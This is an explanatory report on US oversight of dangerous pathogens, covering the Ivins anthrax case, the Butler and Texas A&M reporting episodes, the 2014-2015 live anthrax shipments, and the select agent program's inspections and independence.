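In 2024 the government barred no one on grounds related to terrorist organisations or hostile states. Most of the 18 people it refused had a problem with their immigration status or a criminal conviction. Keeping them away from anthrax may be sensible, but their exclusion is weak evidence that the check has prevented an attack.

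### The case against Ivins

Bruce Ivins joined the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in 1980 and worked on anthrax vaccines there for more than 20 years. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Ivins alone mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, so no court heard the case.

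The investigation eventually centred on a flask of spores labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created in 1997 and maintained. By 2007 the FBI had concluded from genetic tests that the spores in the letters descended from that flask. This cleared Steven Hatfill, an earlier suspect who had worked at the institute but never had access to the rooms that held the flask. Roughly a hundred people had access to it, according to WMD Junction's *New Questions About the FBI's Anthrax Case*, and investigators say they ruled out everyone except Ivins.

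The rest of the case was circumstantial. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he did not usually do at other times, and he could not give investigators a good reason for it. The vaccine program was in trouble before the attacks and recovered after them. The envelopes came from a batch that post offices near Ivins's home had sold. The sender used a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, outside the office of a sorority that Ivins admitted being obsessed with. A few months after the attacks, Ivins tested the building for anthrax without permission, found it only in his own work area, cleaned it up and told nobody.

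The evidence against Ivins also had gaps. The envelopes carried no fingerprints, the fibres on them did not match anything from the searches, and none of the photocopiers that investigators tested had produced the letters. *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011) reported that Ivins maintained his innocence until he died.

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council to review its scientific work. The council's committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask RMR-1029 but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. Even if the flask was the original source, someone must have grown more bacteria from it to make the powder.

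The committee's findings also weakened the Department of Justice's claim that Ivins was one of very few researchers in the country who could have made such pure spores. The committee found no scientific basis for estimating what skills the work required, and thought the work could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. It took no position on whether Ivins was guilty, and it did not review the police work on matters such as the late-night hours and the envelopes.

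The review therefore weakened one important part of the case, the link to the flask, which had narrowed the search to people at the institute and two other laboratories. The remaining evidence is substantial, but no defence lawyer could challenge it at trial, so Ivins should be described only as the person the government holds responsible.

### What the institute missed

A second review looked at Ivins's mental health. At the Justice Department's request, a federal judge in 2009 authorised a panel of mostly psychiatrists to study his sealed medical records. The panel's 2011 report concluded that Ivins "was psychologically disposed to undertake the mailings", according to the Arizona Daily Star. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) reports the panel's view that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented".

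This is weaker support for Ivins's guilt than it may seem. The panel began its work after the FBI had named a culprit, and warning signs are easy to find in the records of someone already accused. Its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had also advised the FBI on the anthrax investigation.

The panel's findings about security screening do not depend on whether Ivins was guilty. CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press story from March 2011, describes several failures:

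- Ivins left his psychiatric history off the medical forms that he had to complete each year.
- He did name a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before joining the institute, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records.
- He had signed several waivers that would have let investigators see his medical files.
- In his last months at work, colleagues saw his condition deteriorate, including a black eye from a drunken fall, and many of them did not report it.

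According to the panel, the history would have disqualified Ivins from a secret-level clearance, and so from access to anthrax, if officials had known about it. The information was "readily available in the medical record", according to the report as quoted by ABC News. The Army nevertheless granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

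The security risk assessment did not exist in 2001, but it would probably have made no difference. Ivins was a US government scientist with no publicly known conviction. Seeing a psychiatrist is not one of the nine grounds, and the mental health ground requires a formal adjudication or a commitment to an institution. Lawfare quotes the panel's view that only an involuntary commitment prevented Ivins from carrying out a mass shooting, but that commitment came in July 2008, weeks before his death.

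Another, more direct reason to doubt the check is that Ivins himself presumably passed it at least once, while the FBI was investigating the attacks. The check became compulsory in 2003, and he kept his access to the anthrax strain used in the letters until November 2007, when the Army revoked it after an FBI search of his house.

### Suitability rules for Tier 1 agents

President Obama signed Executive Order 13546 on 2 July 2010. The order required the health and agriculture departments to identify the most dangerous select agents, which became Tier 1, and to match security rules to the risk. It also set up a panel of federal experts, whose tasks included advising on the reliability of people with access to Tier 1 agents.

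The departments put the new requirements into the select agent rules in October 2012. Since then, an entity with a Tier 1 agent has had to add its own initial and continuing suitability assessments to the FBI check. Staff must report incidents or conditions, in themselves or in colleagues, that could affect someone's ability to work safely with the agents or protect them from theft. The entity must train staff in how to make these reports and what happens next, and hold a yearly briefing on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour by insiders.

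These duties closely match the failures in Ivins's case. Colleagues who notice drunkenness or a collapse in someone's health must now report it, and the laboratory must have a procedure for handling the report. Self-reporting is a weaker safeguard, since Ivins evaded a version of it every year by leaving things off a form.

The regulation does not define suitability, list grounds for disqualification, or require a laboratory to obtain medical records or interview former employers. Two universities could therefore assess the same scientist very differently and both comply. In *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, Jonsson, Cole and colleagues (2013) describe how a group of university laboratories approached the task. They ask, for instance, whether a new employee's probationary period is long enough to judge their willingness to follow rules.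 They also want everyone with access to watch for abnormal behaviour, including aggression, depression, high stress and suspicious conduct.

### Objections and evidence

Critics doubt that anyone can predict which scientist will turn to terrorism. The psychiatrists who studied Ivins did not try to draw up a profile of a bioterrorist, and according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of them believes such a profile exists.

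Attackers are also so rare that a psychological test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that one of the 8,902 approved people is planning an attack, and that a test would identify nine in ten attackers while wrongly flagging only one in 20 innocent people. Even under these generous assumptions, the test would flag about 445 innocent people and have a one-in-ten chance of missing the attacker. Laboratories would lose many good scientists if they removed everyone the test flagged, and would gain little from the test if they ignored most of the flags.

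Supporters can reply that suitability monitoring is useful even if it doesn't predict terrorism, because colleagues can notice when someone is drunk, exhausted or ignoring procedures, and each of these is a good reason to keep a person away from anthrax for a while. This argument is convincing for the rules as a safety measure but less so as a security measure, because a sober and careful employee with a grievance may give colleagues nothing to report. Ronald Schouten, a member of the Ivins panel, calls dangerous insiders "grievance collectors" in NTI's *Risky Business*, but many people have grievances at work and hardly any attack anyone. Before his decline, Ivins's colleagues knew him as a mild eccentric who juggled at children's parties and wrote poems for people who were leaving.

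The privacy objection is partly practical. Jonsson and colleagues list depression alongside violence as something to watch for, and scientists who expect to lose access if they are diagnosed may avoid seeing a doctor. The laboratory would then know less about its staff, and some of them would be more ill. The Ivins panel nevertheless recommended that the military require medical waivers from everyone who seeks or keeps a security clearance. Its findings are a better argument for following up specific clues than for requiring more waivers, because Ivins had already signed waivers that investigators did not use.

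Intrusive rules could also drive researchers away from important work. The program's figures show no exodus from Tier 1 agents in particular. The share of registered entities that hold one has averaged around 50% since 2015 and was 52% in 2024, although the total number of entities fell. These figures are only modestly reassuring because they begin three years after the rule, so they would miss anyone who left at once, and they count institutions rather than the scientists who chose another field.

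Direct evidence that suitability programs work is scarce. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national reliability program for select agent workers. It found too little evidence that such programs reduce the insider threat to justify the burden on laboratories. The 2012 rule still adopted a version, limited to Tier 1.

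The program has not published the figures that would help to settle the question. Its 2024 annual report gives the number of people the FBI barred, but not the number laboratories turned away or suspended after their own assessments, or how often staff reported a colleague. Insider attacks are so rare that their absence since 2012 proves very little. The number of people removed from access, with the reasons, would be more useful.

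The closest available figure comes from the confidential systems that the two departments' inspectors general run for reporting safety and security concerns, which have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015 and only one in 2024. These numbers show that very few people go outside their own institution, but staff may still be speaking up internally, since most concerns about a colleague would presumably go to the Responsible Official. Haines and Gronvall (2023), in *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, found that the government had still not created the anonymous, non-punitive incident-reporting system that federal advisers had recommended after a series of laboratory accidents in 2014.

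Ivins's employer already had several parts of a suitability program, including annual medical disclosures and background investigations. These measures failed mainly because people did not act on what they saw or look into what they were permitted to find out, and a new rule can only partly correct that. The Army finally suspended Ivins from all its laboratories in March 2008 because he had failed to report a laboratory accident immediately.

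## Thomas Butler and Texas A&M: what happens to those who report and those who do not

The Army could suspend Ivins for failing to report an accident only because it found out about the accident. A laboratory that reports an incident faces immediate consequences, such as an investigation and a pause in its work, whereas one that stays silent faces consequences only if somebody discovers the incident. Two cases in Texas illustrate the choice. Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported missing vials in January 2003 and went to prison, though mostly for offences unrelated to the vials. Texas A&M University did not tell the government about a 2006 laboratory infection until 14 months later, after a small watchdog group had asked for documents.

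### Butler's report and trial

Butler had run the infectious diseases division at Texas Tech's Health Sciences Center in Lubbock since 1987. In *Destroying the Life and Career of a Valued Physician-Scientist*, a defence of Butler by fellow doctors and scientists, Murray, Anderson and colleagues (2005) write that the antibiotics usually recommended for plague were outdated and in short supply. Butler wanted to show that two drugs that were more widely available would work. In April 2002 he went to Tanzania, grew bacteria from plague patients and took cultures back to Lubbock for more tests.

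On 13 January 2003 Butler told the university's safety officer that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. About 60 investigators from the FBI, the CDC and other agencies arrived the next day. Butler then signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials earlier. He wrote that he had given an "inaccurate explanation" because he knew the bacteria were no threat to the public, and had not expected such a large investigation. Officers arrested him on 15 January for making a false statement to a federal officer, according to CIDRAP News' *Report of missing plague specimens in Texas was false alarm* (2003).

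Butler soon withdrew the statement, which he said he had signed under duress. At his trial he testified that he had no clear memory of destroying the vials but might have done so while cleaning up after an accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Is Sentenced Over Bioterror Scare*. By then he had spent six nights in jail and about nine months under house arrest, and had turned down a plea bargain under which he would have admitted lying and served six months.

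A grand jury indicted Butler on 15 counts in April 2003, mostly for moving plague bacteria illegally and lying about them. In August it added 54 counts about money. Texas Tech had discovered that two drug companies, Pharmacia and Chiron, were splitting the fees for certain clinical studies equally between the university and Butler, apparently without the university's knowledge. The jury's verdicts differed sharply between the two groups of charges, according to *United States v. Butler* (2005), the Fifth Circuit's ruling on his appeal.

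| Charges | Guilty | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, embezzlement and fraud over research contracts | 44 | 10 |
| Transport, export and labelling of plague bacteria | 3 | 9 |
| False statements to FBI agents | 0 | 2 |
| Tax | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 22 |

The three plague convictions arose from a single FedEx package in which Butler returned bacteria to his colleagues in Tanzania. He had no export licence, described the contents as "laboratory materials" and broke the rules on shipping hazardous goods. The Scientist's *Of Cuffs and Custodians* pointed out that the original indictment did not accuse him of breaking the new select agent rules. Those rules, including the current duty to report a loss, took effect on 7 February 2003, 25 days after Butler went to the safety officer.

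Federal guidelines suggested a sentence of 78 to 97 months. Judge Sam Cummings imposed 24 months, a $15,000 fine and $38,675 in restitution to the university. *Excerpt from Sentencing Hearing* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2004) records his reasons. Butler had exported the bacteria only once, for research, and nobody was harmed. A Commerce Department official had testified that Butler would very likely have received permission if he had asked. The judge also credited Butler's earlier research with saving millions of lives.

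Butler told the court he had never imagined that "reporting missing vials in the laboratory would lead to a criminal procedure". He lost his tenured post and his medical licence, and agreed to pay the university $250,000. The Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions and the sentence in October 2005, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2006.

### The prosecutors' case

Prosecutors did not accept that they were punishing Butler for coming forward. They argued at trial that he had made up the story of the missing vials to distract Texas Tech's investigators, according to OODA Loop (2003). The university had written to him on 9 January 2003 to say that it was opening a further investigation into his contracts and to ask for a reply by 21 January. He reported the vials missing four days after that letter.

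The prosecutors also had solid evidence on the other charges. The university had sent Butler six memos telling him not to sign contracts with funders for work done there. He had correctly shipped infectious or other dangerous goods more than 30 times during the 1990s, and his office contained a CDC document stating that exporting plague bacteria required a permit. Robert Webster, one of the prosecutors, called the contracts "fraud and blatant theft" in The Scientist's *Butler's Last Stand*. The jury convicted Butler of stealing $332,175.

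The jury acquitted Butler on both counts of lying to the FBI. If the prosecutors were nevertheless right about the vials, he is a poor example of an honest reporter, and there was a good reason to prosecute him: a false report of stolen plague bacteria, 15 months after the anthrax letters, would have wasted the time of dozens of investigators and frightened the public. His lawyer Jonathan Turley argued that nobody would start a national alarm to hide the accidental destruction of some vials. The prosecutors' theory does include a motive, but it depends heavily on the timing.

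Butler's defenders also disputed the allegation of fraud. A former Texas Tech dean, who co-wrote the article by Murray and colleagues, had known about Butler's grants and consultancies and encouraged him to use them to fund his research and salary. The appeal judges nevertheless found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that he had meant to defraud the university.

The contract convictions therefore had a sound legal basis, and the university was already looking into the payments before the vials went missing. But Butler's report probably made his position much worse. It brought the FBI to his laboratory. Without it, the government might never have noticed a package that had arrived safely in Tanzania, and the dispute over money might have stayed between Butler and his employer.

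### Whether the case discouraged reporting

Many scientists protested, but most of them were worried about the effect on research rather than on reporting. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine, Alberts and Fineberg (2003), wrote to the attorney general that the case might discourage scientists from starting or continuing work on bioterrorism. Four Nobel laureates, Agre, Altman and colleagues (2003), complained in *Statement by Nobel Laureates* that a man who "voluntarily reported missing material" was being repaid with a ruined career, but they too predicted that scientists would be reluctant to do the research.

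A scientist who had lost a vial might understandably draw a different lesson and keep quiet. Murray and colleagues called Butler's situation a "cautionary tale" for anyone working with agents that terrorists might use. Turley (2013) complained of unequal treatment after another institution lost a vial in 2013 and said it had probably disappeared during cleaning. He contrasted that calm explanation with the "absurd federal prosecution" of his client. His comparison leaves out Butler's conflicting accounts and the FedEx package, which gave prosecutors much more to pursue than a missing vial.

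Most people who reported a loss or release in the following years had little trouble with the authorities. According to the annual figures in CDC's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2017), 26 reports from 2003 to 2008, or about one in ten, involved an apparent breach of the select agent rules. These were usually referred to civil investigators. But a scientist who is afraid to report is more likely to have heard of Butler's case than of these figures.

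Nobody can measure how much the case discouraged reporting, because the national count began three weeks after Butler's arrest and there is no earlier figure for comparison. The low numbers in the first few years could reflect a chilling effect, widespread ignorance of a new rule, or both.

### What Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006 a Texas A&M worker caught *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes brucellosis, while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne bacteria. By April, blood tests on three other workers pointed to exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university should have told the CDC about both incidents immediately, but it reported neither.

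The Sunshine Project, a non-profit group in Austin that monitored biodefence research, began asking the university for records in October 2006. On 10 April 2007 the university released emails about the *Brucella* infection, according to Scoop. According to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007), the university reported the infection to the CDC that month, after the group's inquiry, and CDC inspectors visited from 16 to 18 April. The university released documents on the Q fever cases on 25 June, and the group published the news in *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again*.

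The group had used Texas's public records law, which applies to state universities. A private company could have refused the same request, and the 2002 act would have kept the CDC from releasing a report about a named laboratory. Texas A&M's exposure therefore depended on its status as a public university and on the persistence of a few outsiders.

On 30 June the CDC ordered Texas A&M to stop all work with select agents. The order affected five laboratories, four lead scientists and 120 employees, and was the first time the CDC had halted all such research at a facility pending an inspection, according to Campus Safety's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M* (2007).

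In late July the CDC sent a team of 18, which found many more problems than the two incidents. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) summarises the team's 21-page report:

- Unapproved people had gained access to select agents at least seven times.
- The CDC had not approved some of the experiments, including work with *Brucella*.
- Three vials of a select agent were missing from one research group's stock.
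- The aerosol chamber opened directly into the laboratory.
- Staff who worked with *Brucella* had not had the appropriate blood tests.

The university also admitted that the infected worker was not authorised to work with *Brucella*. A prompt report in 2006 would probably have revealed this and the unapproved experiments. Documents the university later released describe an accident in April 2004, when a graduate student injected her own hand with *Brucella*. According to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M chief vows to fix biodefense lab problems*, the university does not appear to have reported that accident either.

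University officials said they had thought they had to report only confirmed illnesses. This could explain why they did not report the Q fever cases, and the confusion may have been genuine. Keith Rhodes, chief technologist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, listed uncertainty about the meaning of "exposure" among the lessons of the case when he testified that October (Rhodes 2007, *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*). But a misunderstanding of the rule cannot explain the failure to report the *Brucella* infection, which was a confirmed illness.

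In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty for breaches of the select agent rules. According to HHS OIG's list of settlements, the agency alleged that the university had, among other things, failed to report exposures, investigate the three workers' test results and keep track of who had access. The university denied liability, as every party that settled did.

CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* reports that, according to a spokesman for the inspector general, the rules allowed up to $500,000 for each of more than a dozen violations, which would put the maximum penalty above $6 million. Katsnelson's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reports that the university itself had proposed the $1 million. It paid promptly in the hope of ending the suspension, then in its eighth month. The suspension affected so many people for so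 long that it may well have cost more than the fine.

The case gave other universities a strong reason to report. Total reports more than tripled between 2007 and 2009. The penalty and clearer instructions probably both contributed, but their effects cannot be separated because the CDC released its new guidance on reporting in the same month as the settlement.

### Why a laboratory might stay silent

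Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how these pressures interact. Suppose that a laboratory has an accident and that reporting it will cost $100,000 in staff time and delayed work. If the laboratory hides the accident and the government finds out, it will pay the same $100,000 plus a $900,000 penalty for hiding it. Someone who cared only about money would report when

p × ($100,000 + $900,000) > $100,000,

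where p is the probability of detection. The two choices cost the same when p is 10%. Below that, silence is cheaper.

Now suppose the accident would also reveal another violation, such as letting an unapproved person work with the agent, which carries a $300,000 penalty. A laboratory that reports is certain to pay this penalty, but one that hides the accident pays it only if caught. Reporting is now cheaper on average than hiding only if the probability of detection is above about 31%, rather than 10%.

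| Situation | Chance of detection | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident only | 5% | $100,000 | $50,000 | Hide |
| Accident only | 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 | Report |
| Accident and another violation | 20% | $400,000 | $260,000 | Hide |
| The same, but prompt reporters pay no penalty for the other violation | 20% | $100,000 | $260,000 | Report |

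A laboratory with other violations to hide has the least reason to report an accident, but it is also the one a regulator most needs to inspect. Texas A&M was in that position in 2006, though there is no evidence that its officials reasoned this way. Such a laboratory would be more likely to report if the regulator detected more hidden accidents, penalized hiding them more heavily, or treated those who report promptly with leniency. Leniency does not require the regulator to find more hidden accidents.

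Fear of an extreme outcome works in the opposite direction. If people believe that any accident the government learns about carries a 5% chance of a prosecution that would cost them $4 million, the expected cost of reporting rises by $200,000. In the second row of the table, the expected cost of hiding rises by only $40,000, because the government learns of one hidden accident in five. Reporting would then cost $300,000 and hiding $240,000, so hiding would be cheaper again. A single notorious case could therefore affect many decisions even if prosecutions are rare.

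Real decisions also involve conscience and concern for colleagues who may need treatment, both of which favour reporting. The person who decides whether to report may not be the one who is punished. Texas A&M paid its fine from its research-compliance budget, whereas Butler went to prison. A junior scientist who has just had a needlestick may worry about their career even if reporting would do the university very little harm.

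Leniency needs limits, or laboratories could break the rules freely and report themselves whenever an inspection was due. One answer is to forgive honest mistakes that people report promptly and to punish deliberate breaches and concealment. Aviation has a roughly similar system, which generally spares pilots a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional mistake. *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs* (CIDRAP News, 2007) reports that Texas A&M's president was among the witnesses who supported no-fault reporting on that model at a House hearing in October 2007. The university had an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports it.

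### How the program treats violations now

The settlements offer some evidence that disclosing violations reduces the penalty, but it is weak. In 2009 a Wisconsin university paid $40,000 for running restricted experiments without approval, having disclosed them itself and cooperated fully. Texas A&M paid many times more, but it also faced many more allegations. A South Dakota laboratory also paid $40,000, in 2010, for letting unauthorised people into areas where it kept select agents. HHS OIG does not credit that laboratory with any disclosure, so the Wisconsin university may have received no discount for its own.

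Later penalties have also been well below $1 million. A Utah laboratory paid $250,000 in 2017 after allegedly giving access to someone without FBI approval, according to HHS OIG's *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017). An Arizona university paid $165,000 over issues including its inventory records and safety procedures, according to HHS OIG's *Arizona Research University Agreed to Pay $165,000*.

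The Federal Select Agent Program now handles most serious violations without a penalty. It can use corrective action plans even for serious and recurring problems, as long as these pose no imminent risk to health or agriculture. In 2024 it received hundreds of reports of losses and releases but made only one referral, to the agriculture department's investigators. An entity that reports an accident therefore has little reason to expect a fine, although it may still worry about its reputation and the work an investigation would involve.

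The program's published list of enforcement options, however, does not distinguish between violations that an entity discloses and those that inspectors find, so a laboratory has to infer from past cases whether disclosure will bring leniency. Criminal investigation is also possible. In 2024, the program notified the FBI of 14 matters after inspections suggested possible crimes. Prosecutors still bring charges like those in Butler's first indictment. According to the Justice Department's *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health*, they have accused two researchers there of conspiring to smuggle monkeypox into the country and of lying to federal officers.

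If an institution decides not to report a problem, its employees can still do so through the inspectors general's confidential hotlines. Each report then goes to FSAP, which assesses whether anyone broke the rules. The only report in 2024 went to the agriculture department's inspector general, who referred it to the health department's.

Such low use could mean almost everyone is satisfied with how their employer handles problems, but the hotlines also offer limited protection. The average registered entity has about 39 approved people, and far fewer may have been in the room when an accident happened. A detailed complaint could therefore identify its author even if the inspector general doesn't name them. At Texas A&M, the infected worker and several officials knew about the *Brucella* case for about a year, but the CDC learned of it only because an outside group requested records.

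## The live anthrax shipments of 2014 and 2015

A laboratory may fail to report an incident because, unlike at Texas A&M, nobody there knows it has happened. In June 2014 the CDC realised that one of its own laboratories had given colleagues anthrax samples that might still contain live bacteria. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory had been sending out live anthrax for more than a decade. Staff at both laboratories believed the bacteria were dead, and both laboratories were registered with the program and open to its inspectors.

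### Two federal laboratories

Scientists often kill a pathogen while preserving the features they want to study, a process called inactivation. Dead samples let people develop vaccines or test detection equipment without the precautions that the live organism requires.

On 5 June 2014, a scientist on the CDC's Roybal campus in Atlanta prepared samples from eight select agents, including anthrax, according to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*. PBS NewsHour's *As many as 75 scientists exposed to anthrax bacteria, CDC says* (2014) reported that staff then used the samples in three other laboratories on the campus, none of which was equipped for live anthrax. On 13 June, a scientist in the original laboratory noticed unexpected growth on a test plate. CDC officials told Congress that from then on they could not rule out that the recipients had been at risk.

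The CDC monitored about 75 employees and gave them antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reported that up to 70 staff were potentially exposed. Nobody fell ill. By July the CDC had concluded that exposure to live bacteria was "not impossible" but "extremely unlikely", as Occupational Health & Safety's *CDC Director Closes Flu Laboratory* (2014) reported. The CDC blamed the incident mainly on the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff.

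Two other discoveries that year raised doubts about federal laboratories. A CDC influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the dangerous H5N1 strain, then a select agent, and shipped the mixture to an Agriculture Department laboratory. CDC investigators found that staff did not properly understand the select agent reporting rules, which the CDC itself enforced, and that this helped to delay the report. In July, workers clearing out a cold room at the National Institutes of Health found six sealed vials of smallpox in a box from 1954. Two still contained live virus, according to Haines and Gronvall, although only two laboratories in the world are allowed to keep smallpox. The White House responded by ordering federal laboratories to pause, review their safety practices and search their stores.

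The Army's problem was much larger. Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah, supplied killed anthrax for research on detecting biological threats. According to GAO, it sent 575 shipments containing live bacteria to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world from 2004 to 2015. GAO reported that the Defense Department discovered the problem itself. Officials then took several months to trace all the shipments. Agency documents record no infections, severe illnesses or deaths.

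An Army investigation that ended in December 2015 could not attribute the shipments to a single cause, but it concluded that Dugway's senior managers had "allowed a culture of complacency to flourish at the facility". Staff had several times found live bacteria in batches that should have been dead, but these failures prompted no review of the procedures until the shipments were discovered. The program suspended the registration of Dugway's Life Sciences Division on 31 August 2015 and required a corrective action plan. The health department's inspector general sent a violation letter but imposed no fine.

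### How a declaration removed every control

The select agent rules sensibly exclude killed pathogens, since dead bacteria cannot infect anyone and many laboratories that need them could not meet the requirements for a Tier 1 agent. But in practice a sample was excluded once the laboratory holding it decided it was dead, and the government did not check each one.

| Control | Anthrax on the register | Anthrax declared dead |
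|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The laboratory lists each stored vial and its location | The vial is off the inventory |
| Transfer | The program approves each shipment in advance | The laboratory ships it like other harmless material |
| Recipient | Only a laboratory registered for anthrax may receive it | Any laboratory may receive it |
| People | The FBI checks everyone with access | Nobody needs approval |
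| Accidents | The laboratory reports a release immediately | Nobody sees anything to report |

The controls all depended on the laboratory's judgement of whether a vial was live, so they were not independent layers of protection. If three controls each independently missed one in ten misdirected live vials, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But a live vial that its laboratory has declared dead gets past them every time, because nobody applies the controls to it.

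Live anthrax remained a select agent even when labelled as inactivated, so Dugway's shipments were unauthorised transfers. GAO notes that laboratories already had to report a release caused by failed inactivation, but a laboratory could do so only if it knew the inactivation had failed. An inspector could have compared Dugway's inventory with its freezers and found no discrepancy while live anthrax was being shipped, because the inventory did not count samples believed to be inactivated.

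Missing records also made the error harder to correct. Some laboratories recorded where they sent inactivated material, but others did not, because no federal guidance called for it. The Defense Department therefore had to reconstruct more than a decade of shipments during its response.

A register can miss items it should cover when the regulated party decides for itself that the rules do not apply, as when an AI developer judges that a model falls below a legal threshold. The smallpox vials were missed because the people responsible for the room had forgotten them, not because anyone had declared them harmless. A search can find forgotten vials, but it will not reveal that a sample labelled dead is live.

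Such errors can cause serious harm. In China in 2004, two researchers were exposed to the SARS coronavirus in samples that a laboratory had not fully inactivated. They infected others, and one person died. Similar errors have also involved private laboratories and toxins. In November 2016 the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to one of the department's training centres since 2011, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017).

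### Reports the program could not find

Two weeks before the Dugway discovery, Congress had asked GAO to examine failed inactivation, according to the transcript of a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives (2016). When GAO asked the program how many such failures laboratories had reported between 2003 and 2015, officials named 10. GAO then searched the program's database and found 11 more.

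The laboratories had therefore reported all 21 incidents, but program officials had overlooked more than half of them. Form 3 had no category for failed inactivation and did not require laboratories to use the term in their descriptions, so officials could not easily search for such incidents. They told GAO that a fuller reading of the reports might reveal more. Officials could tell Congress how many releases had occurred each year, but they could not tell that inactivation kept failing.

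The true number is higher by an unknown amount. Health officials said a failure may go unnoticed if nobody tests the material or falls ill. The rules and the main safety manual did not clearly define inactivation, so scientists were unsure when to report failures. Laboratories did not have to report failures with most pathogens outside the select agent list to any federal agency. GAO found one such failure, involving tuberculosis bacteria, that only the laboratory had known about.

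GAO also asked what the government had done about the 21 incidents. Its case-by-case list gives these totals:

| Type of laboratory | Incidents | Referred for investigation | Corrective action plan | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Academic | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Private | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The only fine was $150,000, for a private laboratory's anthrax incident in 2004. GAO was most critical of how the program handled two incidents at the CDC in 2014: the anthrax incident in June, and one in December in which scientists mixed up two sets of Ebola samples and sent the live set to a laboratory with less protection. APHIS handled both cases because the CDC could not investigate itself, and it referred neither. Its officials said they had seen no clear wrongdoing or persistent problem, but they had no written criteria for referrals and had not documented the decision.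 The CDC's side of the program had written criteria, and it had referred incidents elsewhere that seemed no more serious to GAO.

The program referred six of the 11 incidents at federal laboratories for investigation, compared with four of the 10 at universities and companies. Federal laboratories received fewer corrective action plans, but such plans did not exist before March 2008, and more than half of the federal incidents happened before then. These numbers are too small to establish a bias for or against federal laboratories. They support GAO's narrower complaint that nobody could explain from the program's records why it had treated similar cases differently.

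The health and agriculture departments accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including a clear definition of inactivation, a better reporting form and consistent criteria for enforcement.

### Independence, priorities and staff

In a 2017 report on the whole program, GAO found shortcomings in its independence, inspections, expertise, transparency and enforcement. The CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that the program regulates. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS led inspections of CDC laboratories, and a March 2015 amendment assigned the CDC to lead inspections of Agriculture Department laboratories. APHIS nevertheless led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories later that year, including one at a laboratory APHIS owned. Officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment.

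Even when the two agencies followed the agreement, the separation was incomplete. CDC inspectors helped inspect CDC laboratories because they knew more about human pathogens than their APHIS colleagues did.

The criticism of inspection priorities applies more directly to Dugway. Many of the experts and laboratory staff whom GAO consulted thought inspectors spent too much time counting vials and checking paperwork. Some described lengthy reviews to make sure a "Rob" in one record matched a "Robert" in another. Counting vials could not have uncovered the Dugway shipments, because the vials involved were no longer on the inventory. Some experts said the program should have put more emphasis on verifying that laboratory procedures worked.

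APHIS officials replied that Congress had created the program to deal with security, and that laboratories were responsible for carrying out their own biosafety plans. They added that an inspector can easily check whether a door has a lock but will struggle to judge whether people work safely behind it. The difficulty is real, but it also explains how a program can drift towards measuring what is easy to measure. The program had recorded no thefts since 2003, and its most prominent failures had all been accidents.

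The program also lacked a good way to decide where to focus inspections. A 2015 internal CDC review, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, found that select agent laboratories had no standard process for identifying their riskiest activities. In 2017, the health department's inspector general suggested that the CDC might consider a laboratory's past losses and releases when scoring risk. That could direct inspectors to real problems, but a laboratory that expects extra inspections after each report would have another reason not to report incidents.

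Staffing problems made all of this harder. In August 2017 the CDC had 51 inspector positions, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11. APHIS inspectors generally spent half to three-quarters of their time travelling. One APHIS security specialist had to inspect ventilation systems, which was outside his expertise. In 2016 the CDC took from four to 224 business days to issue an inspection report, and 27% of reports missed the 30-day target, though the program has since become much faster. One laboratory lost a grant because the program took more than a year to approve an amendment to its registration.

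### The argument over a separate regulator

At a meeting that GAO convened, one expert argued that oversight cannot be independent if the agencies regulate themselves, and others said that the agencies might have a conflict of interest in overseeing their own laboratories. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict until 1974, because it both promoted the nuclear power industry and oversaw it. Congress responded to criticism of this conflict by creating a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

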